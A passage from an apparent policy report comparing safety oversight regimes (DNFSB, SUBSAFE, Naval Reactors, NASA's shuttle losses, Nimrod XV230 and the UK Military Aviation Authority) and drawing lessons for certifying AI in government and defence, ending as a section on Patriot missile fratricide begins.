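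To test this, Konisky and Teodoro chose facilities that do much the same work whether they are publicly or privately owned. Their data on the Clean Air Act covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. They estimated the effect of public ownership, controlling for each facility's past violations and features such as its size, for local poverty and unemployment, and for differences between states and years.

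| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely |
| "High-priority" air violation in a given year | 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more |
| Fine after breaking air rules | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely (not statistically significant) |

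The percentages make some small differences look large. For both kinds of air violation, the gap was about one percentage point a year. Regulators were also almost as likely to sanction public plants and hospitals as private ones for breaking air rules, but they were less likely to fine the public ones.

The largest gap was in testing and reporting failures. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better sign of how well managers comply than exceeding a health limit, which can happen because a utility's river is dirty. Military doctors likewise cut back most on tests when their patients could not sue.

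Public and private facilities may still differ in ways the data do not capture. For example, public hospitals often treat patients whom others turn away, and may have less money for equipment. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that public and private water systems differed little, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs. Most of the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals were federal, so the study offers limited evidence about an organisation like the Energy Department. When Indiana University announced the findings in *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*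 (2015), Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

### A safety board that cannot give orders

In 1988, before the raid, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the weapons plants. The board is an independent agency with five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff includes inspectors based at major sites. The board's oversight covers the design, operation and closure of plants, but not the Navy's reactors, which have their own safety programme, or the design of the weapons.

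The board's main power is to publish formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly but may reject them. If the secretary accepts one, the department must draw up a plan and carry it out. The board can also investigate accidents and demand reports by a deadline, but it cannot fine anyone or order a plant to close. Congress thus left the secretary in charge of both production and safety, but made it harder to ignore a warning without the public knowing.

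Some recommendations have led to physical changes. In 2009 the board warned about PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos. By the laboratory's own analysis, a severe earthquake followed by a fire could expose someone outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose. The department accepted the recommendation, moved plutonium into safer containers and strengthened the building. Rejected recommendations can also have some effect. In 2019 the department rejected one about tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and the board then required annual reports on safety improvements there.

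It is much harder to show that the board reduced accidents overall. The plants released far less after 1988 than in the 1950s, but the Cold War was ending and most production had stopped. State regulation, court cases and new contracts also began at about the same time. The New Mexico drum burst while the board was in place. No comparable group of weapons plants operated without a board, so the best evidence is individual cases like PF-4, where the department fixed a hazard after the board pressed it to.

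### The board in 2026

The board has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It lost its three-member quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired. Another member left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Members could once stay on until a successor arrived, but Congress restricted this in the defence act for fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

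After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. It can still give advice, but the secretary does not have to respond. Exchange Monitor reported that the departing acting chair delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department. The staff have continued to inspect plants and review safety documents.

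The board now sees less of what happens at the sites. On 10 March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials instructed site managers not to give it draft safety standards or internal deliberations. If managers thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The officials argued that the board is purely advisory, that its staff had sometimes overreached, and that the department must keep executive decisions confidential.

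In a reply to the energy secretary that April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it "considers necessary". The secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their work. The department had tried similar restrictions in 2018, and Congress responded by amending the law. The amendment forbids the board from publishing confidential deliberations, which would make little sense if the board had no right to see them. The board seems to have the stronger legal argument, but its main remedy is to complain to Congress. An outside reviewer of classified AI would have the same problem unless someone could force the agency to hand over its test results.

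The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that by July the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and called its difficulties with access the most significant in its history. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, the board could not complete a review of equipment that protects the explosives from stray electricity. Officials had also approved two permanent waivers there, exempting a storage area and a new project from basic nuclear safety requirements, but would not show the board the technical reviews behind those decisions. In November the board still lacked full access to information about the Nevada nuclear site (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

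The public also sees less, because the board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on how to review them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Publicity matters more to the board than to regulators that can issue fines, because the board cannot.

Meanwhile, the department is increasing weapons production and loosening its rules. In August 2026 it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 internal directives and cancelled four others. The department described the change as a shift from following procedures to accountability for results. In a letter that November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate whether contractors had drafted any of the new language and what safety assessments the department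 did first.

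## The US Navy's submarine safety programme and NASA's Space Shuttle

The US Navy has not lost a submarine since 1968. NASA lost two Space Shuttles, in 1986 and 2003, with seven astronauts aboard each. Neither organisation faced much risk from lawsuits. The Feres doctrine bars claims by submariners' families, and in 1989 a federal appeals court applied it to a claim by the widow of a shuttle pilot who had been a Navy officer. The government later settled with the families of the second shuttle's crew for about $26.6 million, less than 0.2% of what NASA spent in a year. Liability therefore explains little of the difference between the two records.

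### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of attack submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the coast of New England. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. Investigators never established the exact cause. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), a pipe joint in the engine room probably failed. Sea water sprayed onto electrical equipment and caused short circuits, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

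The shipyard already had evidence that some of Thresher's joints were substandard. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% fell short of the standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been substandard.

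The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. Within two months it had created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark on diagrams every structure and component that a submarine needs for those two functions, and the SUBSAFE rules apply to everything they mark.

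The Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence for work inside the boundary. This evidence includes weld forms, assembly records and pressure test results, signed by the worker who did the job. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without it, no matter how skilled the workers or how good their work. The Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine.

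Three separate offices at Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, then have a say:

- The programme manager looks after cost and schedule, and must also make sure that the work follows the safety rules.
- The technical authority consists of engineers with formal power over their own subjects. They set the requirements, and a manager who wants a rule waiver has to get it from them.
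- The submarine safety office audits the shipyards, the contractors, the fleet and headquarters itself.

When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The first approval covers only sea trials, and a second review follows before the submarine may operate without restrictions. Designers and senior managers routinely sail on the trials, so some of the people who vouched for the submarine would die if they were badly wrong.

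One kind of audit examines a particular submarine by inspecting a sample of its equipment and paperwork. The other examines an organisation to see whether its procedures are likely to produce sound work on any submarine.

Certification can also lapse. Whenever anyone works on a part inside the boundary, a procedure called re-entry control requires them to record the work, test it and sign for it. The Navy also inspects critical equipment at fixed intervals, and a submarine that misses its inspections can lose permission to dive. USS Boise, an attack submarine, lost its permission in 2017 because the shipyards had no room for its overhaul, and the Navy went without it for years rather than let it dive uncertified.

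### Losses before and after

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have prevented the loss, but the cause is still disputed.

The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines had already become safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, or about one every six years. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines since SUBSAFE began, instead of one. A smaller fleet and better submarines account for part of the improvement, but much of it is probably due to SUBSAFE.

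An accident in 2005 showed both the value and the limits of SUBSAFE. USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor. SUBSAFE does not cover navigation, so it could not have prevented the collision, but the pressure hull held and the crew managed to surface.

The programme has also had lapses. In 1985 the Navy made the safety office independent, and the office's audits found discrepancies in SUBSAFE work. A senior review group then found that people had begun treating the programme's standards as goals instead of requirements, which Sullivan blamed on complacency after years of success. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel castings for submarines for about three decades before the company discovered it in 2017. The Navy's audits had not caught the fraud, although no submarine sank as a result.

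### Naval Reactors

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the nuclear plants aboard the Navy's ships. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in an executive order, and Congress later provided that the order would remain in force until changed by law. The order, reproduced in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, gives the director an eight-year term, which the secretaries of energy and the Navy can jointly shorten or extend. The director holds posts in both departments, has direct access to both secretaries, and controls everything from research and design to crew training, repairs and the disposal of old reactors.

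The director's eight-year term matters because a bad design may take years to fail. A manager who expects to move on after two or three years can save money now and leave any accident to a successor. A director who serves eight years is more likely to still be in the job if an accident happens, which raises C, the director's personal loss from an accident.

By December 2024 the organisation was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). It has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several, including an explosion in 1985 that killed ten people during refuelling of the submarine K-431 near Vladivostok. American ships and their bases have also released very little radioactivity. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) report in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from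 U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* that the ships and bases together have discharged less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore each year since 1971. All three work for Naval Reactors, and its director approved their findings, but earlier Environmental Protection Agency surveys gave consistent results.

Naval Reactors regulates itself, as the plutonium plants did, and part of it belongs to the same department. Its good record counts against the view that safety always requires a separate regulator. SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices, whereas Naval Reactors concentrates it in one person. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* recounted that Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, described himself to Congress as the programme's chief safety officer too. In both programmes, though, the people who want a ship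 at sea by a certain date cannot relax the technical rules to meet that date. The fleet runs its reactors day to day within limits that Naval Reactors sets.

### Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked out. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers then withdrew the recommendation.

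Earlier flights had damaged O-rings without causing a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the result "the normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually come to see a fault as normal because nothing terrible has happened. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that the same thing happened with insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem.

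In January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused the request. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing and Columbia broke up over Texas.

Foam had also come off during a launch the previous October and struck a booster. NASA flew the next mission anyway. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission's management team looked up the reasoning behind that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

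### How NASA differed from the Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors. One difference was who paid the safety staff. NASA's safety engineers depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding, and the programme could decide how much safety work to "buy". GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. One official at the Johnson Space Center also held several posts at once and was supposed to give an independent assessment of his own activities. SUBSAFE, by contrast, was largely protected from pressure on a programme's budget.

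NASA had also accumulated many rule waivers. It listed 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 involved parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, or about 77%, and had not reviewed more than a third of the waivers in ten years. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, so granting one was not necessarily reckless. But with so many on file, managers could no longer use waivers to identify which risks deserved attention. The Navy granted few waivers, and only with the agreement of people outside the programme.

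The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed that an organisation running dangerous operations should bear the burden of proving that they are safe. After the foam strike, NASA's engineers instead had to show that Columbia was in danger, and they could not do so without the pictures that managers had refused. They relied on a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Morton Thiokol's engineers had similarly complained in 1986 that they felt they had to prove Challenger would fail.

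The board compared failure rates only once, for rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently reviews Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. But the Air Force and private companies flew different rockets and payloads, so the independent checks may explain only part of the gap.

NASA had information about how the Navy worked. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) records that the agency began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 and finished an interim report on 20 December, six weeks before Columbia broke up. Naval Reactors had been teaching its staff about the Challenger accident since 1996. More than 5,000 had taken the course, while NASA had no comparable training on its own disasters.

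### What NASA changed

The board recommended a technical authority that would be the only body able to waive the shuttle's technical standards. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Britain later applied a related idea to military aircraft by creating a separate aviation regulator.

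NASA first set up an engineering and safety centre in Virginia, whose experts could examine problems independently of the programmes. In October 2003 the chairman of the House Science Committee said that NASA's early ideas for reorganising itself fell "significantly short of the mark". NASA eventually created separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, so that specialists could take disagreements with programme managers to more senior officials.

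An early test of the new arrangement came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter aboard the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. This time the objections reached the administrator and he publicly accepted the risk, which had not happened with Columbia. But the objectors had no power to stop the launch, unlike their counterparts in SUBSAFE, who could have stopped a certification.

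The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss before NASA retired it in 2011. That record is weaker evidence of reform than it sounds, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the next 22 safely.

More recent events suggest that some of the old problems returned. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the space station. According to NASA, the mission should have lasted no more than 14 days, but the capsule stayed in orbit for 93 and came back empty. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, put the flight in the same class of mishap as Challenger and Columbia. He said that NASA should have done so from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep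 Boeing's flights on track, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). He also said the most troubling failure was in "decision making and leadership", not hardware (Michigan Public, 2026). Still, NASA chose the cautious way to bring the crew home, even though it caused the agency and Boeing considerable embarrassment.

### Two destroyers in 2017

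The Columbia board picked the Navy programmes because they had succeeded and did not look for organisations that had an independent technical authority and failed anyway, so its comparison cannot show how reliably the arrangement works. The technologies also differed. Naval Reactors had spent nearly fifty years refining one basic design, a reactor cooled by pressurised water. This was partly a choice, since Rickover had tried a liquid-metal reactor in the Navy's second nuclear submarine and then abandoned it. Every shuttle flight involved the stresses of launch and the heat of re-entry, with little margin for error, so NASA might have lost a shuttle even under the Navy's rules.

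The Navy's surface ships are a fairer comparison with its submarines, because both had the same immunity from lawsuits and the same military discipline. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died.

The Navy had no office like those in SUBSAFE that could keep a destroyer in port because its crew lacked training. GAO found that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, a more than fivefold increase since 2015. Commanders who needed ships at sea had approved exceptions until they became routine, like NASA's waivers. On the McCain, sailors who did not fully understand a new touch-screen steering system thought they had lost control of the ship when they had transferred steering to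 another console. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian accidents, blamed the Navy's poor oversight for the crew's lack of training.

After the collisions, the Navy dismissed several senior officers, including the commander of the Seventh Fleet. Officers had always known that a fatal collision could end their careers, but the demand for ships was immediate and a collision was only a possibility. So the Navy's success with submarines seems to have come from rules and offices specific to the submarine programme rather than a general military habit of caution.

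### AI models that change every few months

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that AI research and policy had not yet absorbed what other fields had learned about the safety of automated systems. Some of SUBSAFE's methods, however, would be hard to apply to AI. A submarine's hull lasts for decades, so evidence about a weld remains useful until someone reworks the weld. After a repair, re-entry control limits new tests to the affected parts. Retraining an AI model can unintentionally change its behaviour on other tasks, and engineers cannot isolate the affected part, so they have to test the whole model again.

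An agency could instead certify the safeguards around a model. SUBSAFE certifies that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface, not that it will complete its mission. For AI, the agency would certify the limits on what a model can do, such as which payments it can stop without a person's approval, and a way to switch it off and return to the old procedure. Ordinary software and trained staff can provide these safeguards, which need not change whenever the model does. They would not prevent a wrong answer within the permitted limits, just as SUBSAFE did not prevent the submarine San Francisco from hitting an undersea mountain.

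A technical authority depends less on stable technology. An agency could pay its AI reviewers from a separate budget and give them sole power to waive a required test. It could also make waivers expire whenever the supplier releases a new version, so that old ones don't accumulate. Such an office can work despite frequent change. The Navy amended its submarine safety criteria 37 times in the programme's first 11 years.

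Finding the reviewers would be harder. The Navy's submarine engineers had decades of experience, and Naval Sea Systems Command hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 to replace those who were leaving. Sullivan still worried that the command would soon have too few engineers to oversee its submarines properly. An agency with a handful of AI specialists would have to rely heavily on what the supplier told it.

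Naval Reactors would be the hardest to copy, because its director controls the design of the reactors as well as their use. An agency that rents a commercial model may not know what data the supplier used to train it. It can still refuse an update until its own staff have tested the new version, provided the supplier keeps the old one running. The agency would then spend part of each year using an older model than its rivals, a milder form of the disadvantage the Navy accepted when it kept Boise in port.

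## The loss of Nimrod XV230 and Britain's military safety regulator

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Enemy fire played no part. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the Nimrod's had classed the risk of such a fire as tolerable.

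The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the accident. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented it.

### A hot pipe beside a fuel tank

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in 1969. The fire began in a compartment next to a fuel tank, where fuel could reach a duct at about 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though a leaking pipe joint was possible. The crew could not reach the compartment, and it had no automatic fire extinguisher.

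The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and made mid-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s caused little alarm, much as NASA's managers grew used to falling foam. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

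### Three organisations and one safety case

Safety cases became common in dangerous British industries after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, saw a safety case as a way for operators to satisfy themselves that their work was safe. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

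BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It was supposed to identify each hazard and assess its risk, but it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that when BAE handed over the work in 2004, it deliberately did not tell the ministry how much was unfinished.

The ministry's Nimrod project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

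On the Nimrod, each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the checking. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the safety case and never properly appointed anyone to audit it. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, any of the three offices can stop a certification.

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They could have described how the aircraft behaved after decades of use, which the original design documents could not show. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they used the safety case to confirm what they already believed.

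Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but not whether the safety argument was sound. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard much the same criticisms of railway safety cases.

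Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the ministry to write its own, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff, and to call them "Risk Cases". Authors would then have to find the risks and explain how they are controlled, instead of looking for reassuring evidence, as they do when they have to show that a system is safe.

### Savings targets and careers

Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation. A 1998 defence review led to a target of cutting costs by 20% by 2005–06 at the ministry's logistics organisation, which supported aircraft in service. The saving came to around £1.86 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Logistics Support for Fast Jets* (2007).

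The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* lists the safeguards that disappeared in those years, including the post of RAF chief engineer, full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. A study organised by the Inspectorate in 1998 warned that the Nimrod force was trying to fly as much as before with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

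A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that an officer once had to be on top of airworthiness, but that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The damage an accident would do to an officer's career, C in the formula, was probably still large, but the penalty for missing a savings target was more certain and came sooner. The Nimrod project leader also said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him.

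The cuts cannot explain every failure, because the design flaws were much older and the ministry's savings target did not require BAE to conceal unfinished work or QinetiQ to approve reports it had not read. Haddon-Cave thought the pressure to save money partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. He also rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", because he believed the underlying faults lay in structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

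### Censure, manslaughter and Smith

British law gave the ministry some reason to be careful, but less than it gave a private employer. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes duties on the Crown (the state), but nobody can prosecute the Crown for breaking them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can instead issue a Crown censure if it has enough evidence for a realistic prospect of convicting a private employer. A censure is a formal reprimand on the public record and carries no fine. HSE issued eight between September 2020 and October 2024, six of them to the Ministry of Defence. The latest of those six concerned Staff Sergeant John McKelvie, a reservist who died when his vehicle rolled down a hill during driver training in January 2019. HSE announced the censure more than five years after his death.

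A safety case was also at issue after a gun exploded on a Challenger 2 tank in Wales in 2017, killing Corporals Darren Neilson and Matthew Hatfield. Rheinmetall BAE Systems Land was responsible for producing the safety case for the tank and its gun, and the ministry was responsible for making sure it was adequate. In 2026 HSE authorised the prosecution of the company and a censure of the ministry. Neither decision is a finding of guilt. If the allegations against both are proved, the company can be fined but the ministry cannot.

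The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 went further by allowing prosecutors to charge government departments over deaths caused by gross management failures. But it exempts military operations in which forces face attack or violent resistance, preparation for those operations, and hazardous training. The Act took effect in 2008, too late to apply to the loss of XV230, and a flight over Helmand would probably have been exempt anyway.

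Soldiers' families can also sue for damages. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court considered claims over soldiers killed in Iraq, some in lightly armoured Land Rovers hit by roadside bombs and one when a British tank fired on another. The ministry argued that combat immunity, a rule made by judges, barred the negligence claims over the tank. The court voted four to three to let claims over both kinds of death proceed. The majority held that combat immunity should be narrow and need not cover decisions about equipment and training made well before a battle. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. If a British soldier died because officials had bought an untested AI system, the family could rely on *Smith*, whereas the Feres doctrine would bar an American family's claim.

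None of these laws seems to have driven the reforms that followed XV230. *Smith* was decided three years after the new regulator was set up, the manslaughter law did not apply, and a censure would have carried no financial penalty. The pressure came from 14 deaths, an inquest, and a review in which Haddon-Cave named the people he held responsible. He criticised ten individuals, including two former heads of the logistics organisation. Seven weeks after he published the review, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement welcoming the decision.

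### The Military Aviation Authority

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, headed by an air marshal or an officer of equivalent rank. It regulates every aircraft on the UK Military Aircraft Register, including drones, and its rules apply to civilian contractors as well as the armed forces. Named commanders called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate, and must use a safety case to show how they manage that risk.

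The MAA is separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft, but still part of the ministry. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, whose powers come from a charter issued by the defence secretary. This makes the MAA easier to weaken than a regulator created by Parliament, because a future secretary could rewrite the charter without a new law.

The regulator's own audits show that old habits were hard to change. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), reports that auditors still found a poor understanding of what a good safety case required, especially when the ministry was buying new aircraft. Too many safety cases were collections of evidence with no argument connecting it. Procurement staff often ran the safety cases, although the commanders using the aircraft were supposed to be responsible for the risk. After a research report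 in 2016, the MAA revised its rules so that safety cases would begin earlier and influence what the ministry bought. The findings reflect badly on the ministry but somewhat better on the regulator, which at least examined the quality of the arguments.

It is harder to tell whether the MAA has reduced accidents. In its first ten years, no British military aircraft accident killed more than five people. But in the 20 years before the MAA began, only two had killed more than ten: the loss of XV230 and a Chinook helicopter crash in Scotland in 1994. At that rate, the armed forces had more than a one-in-three chance of going a decade without another accident that deadly, even without any reform.

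Rates of smaller accidents would give more data, but they would not isolate the effect of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The RAF retired its Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2010, and British forces ended combat operations in Afghanistan in 2014, so both the fleet and the risks of its missions changed. Counts of minor incidents can also rise when a regulator persuades crews to report them.

### Rules for dependable AI

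In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive known as JSP 936. It covers AI in weapons, intelligence, logistics and personnel work, but not low-risk office tools. It distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do, which is only recommended.

A project must define the conditions in which its AI will operate and show that the AI performs well enough in them, including in unusual cases. It must also show that the AI behaves safely outside those conditions. The safety case for the wider system must cover any safety risks specific to AI. If a system in use starts behaving outside acceptable limits, staff must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

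Several of the rules address faults that Haddon-Cave found:

| Fault in the Nimrod safety case | Rule in JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Crews and maintainers had no part in it | Projects must involve users in development and testing |
| The ministry accepted a supplier's work without checking it | Bought-in AI must meet the same level of confidence as AI made in-house |
| Staff assumed that past flights proved the aircraft safe | Staff must monitor performance and retest a model after an update |
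| The independent adviser's role was unclear | Large or ethically risky projects should have independent ethics assurance |

The last rule is the weakest because it is only a "should". The directive expects a separate team to verify machine-learning models with data that the developers have not used. But it gives no outside body a general power to refuse approval, like that of a technical authority. The MAA still regulates AI aboard military aircraft, but not software that sorts intelligence reports on the ground.

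The level of approval depends on the project's risk rating. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, who is one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Cases with moderate or minor risk stay within the armed service or other organisation running the project. The rating is based on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose a model discards intelligence reports it classifies as unimportant, and an analyst is supposed to check a sample. If the project assumes careful checking, it may rate the risk as moderate and never send the case to the ministry's top officials. If busy analysts then skip the checks, the real risk is higher than anyone approved. The Nimrod team made a similar mistake when it classed H73 as tolerable. JSP 936 does not require anyone independent of the project to confirm the rating.

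Each major organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the first statements, explains that these officers make sure their organisations have suitable procedures, but do not develop, test or certify AI systems. An officer could therefore truthfully report that the procedures were in place even if a particular system was unsafe. The summary gives no figures for systems that the ministry rejected or withdrew.

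The ministry described its progress as at a "formative stage". The directive's cover note says many of its requirements are aims that not every project can meet immediately, and it lets projects that fall short assess the risk and plan how to comply. That is reasonable for a new policy, but such exceptions can accumulate, as NASA's waivers did. The directive calls for a review at least every two years, with the first due by November 2026.

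Buying AI may be the hardest part. The directive requires staff to keep monitoring a system in use, but the ministry has yet to turn that duty into concrete contract requirements, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. The ministry's organisations all reported difficulty finding enough qualified staff. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer", able to judge what its supplier delivered. In 2025 the ministry warned that some of its own organisations "lack the maturity to act as intelligent customers" for AI.

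## Testing weapons before use: the Patriot missile and the Pentagon's test office

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery's software picks targets and fires at them unless an operator intervenes. The US armed forces already knew from exercises that their equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones worked badly, but had not fixed it.

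The threat of lawsuits gave the military little reason to find the Patriot missile system's faults before using it. The Feres doctrine would have barred a claim by the family of the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot, and the exceptions for wartime combat and injuries abroad would probably have defeated a claim by the British families. Realistic testing can reveal such faults before anyone dies, and the Defense Department has had an office to oversee it since 1983.

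### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

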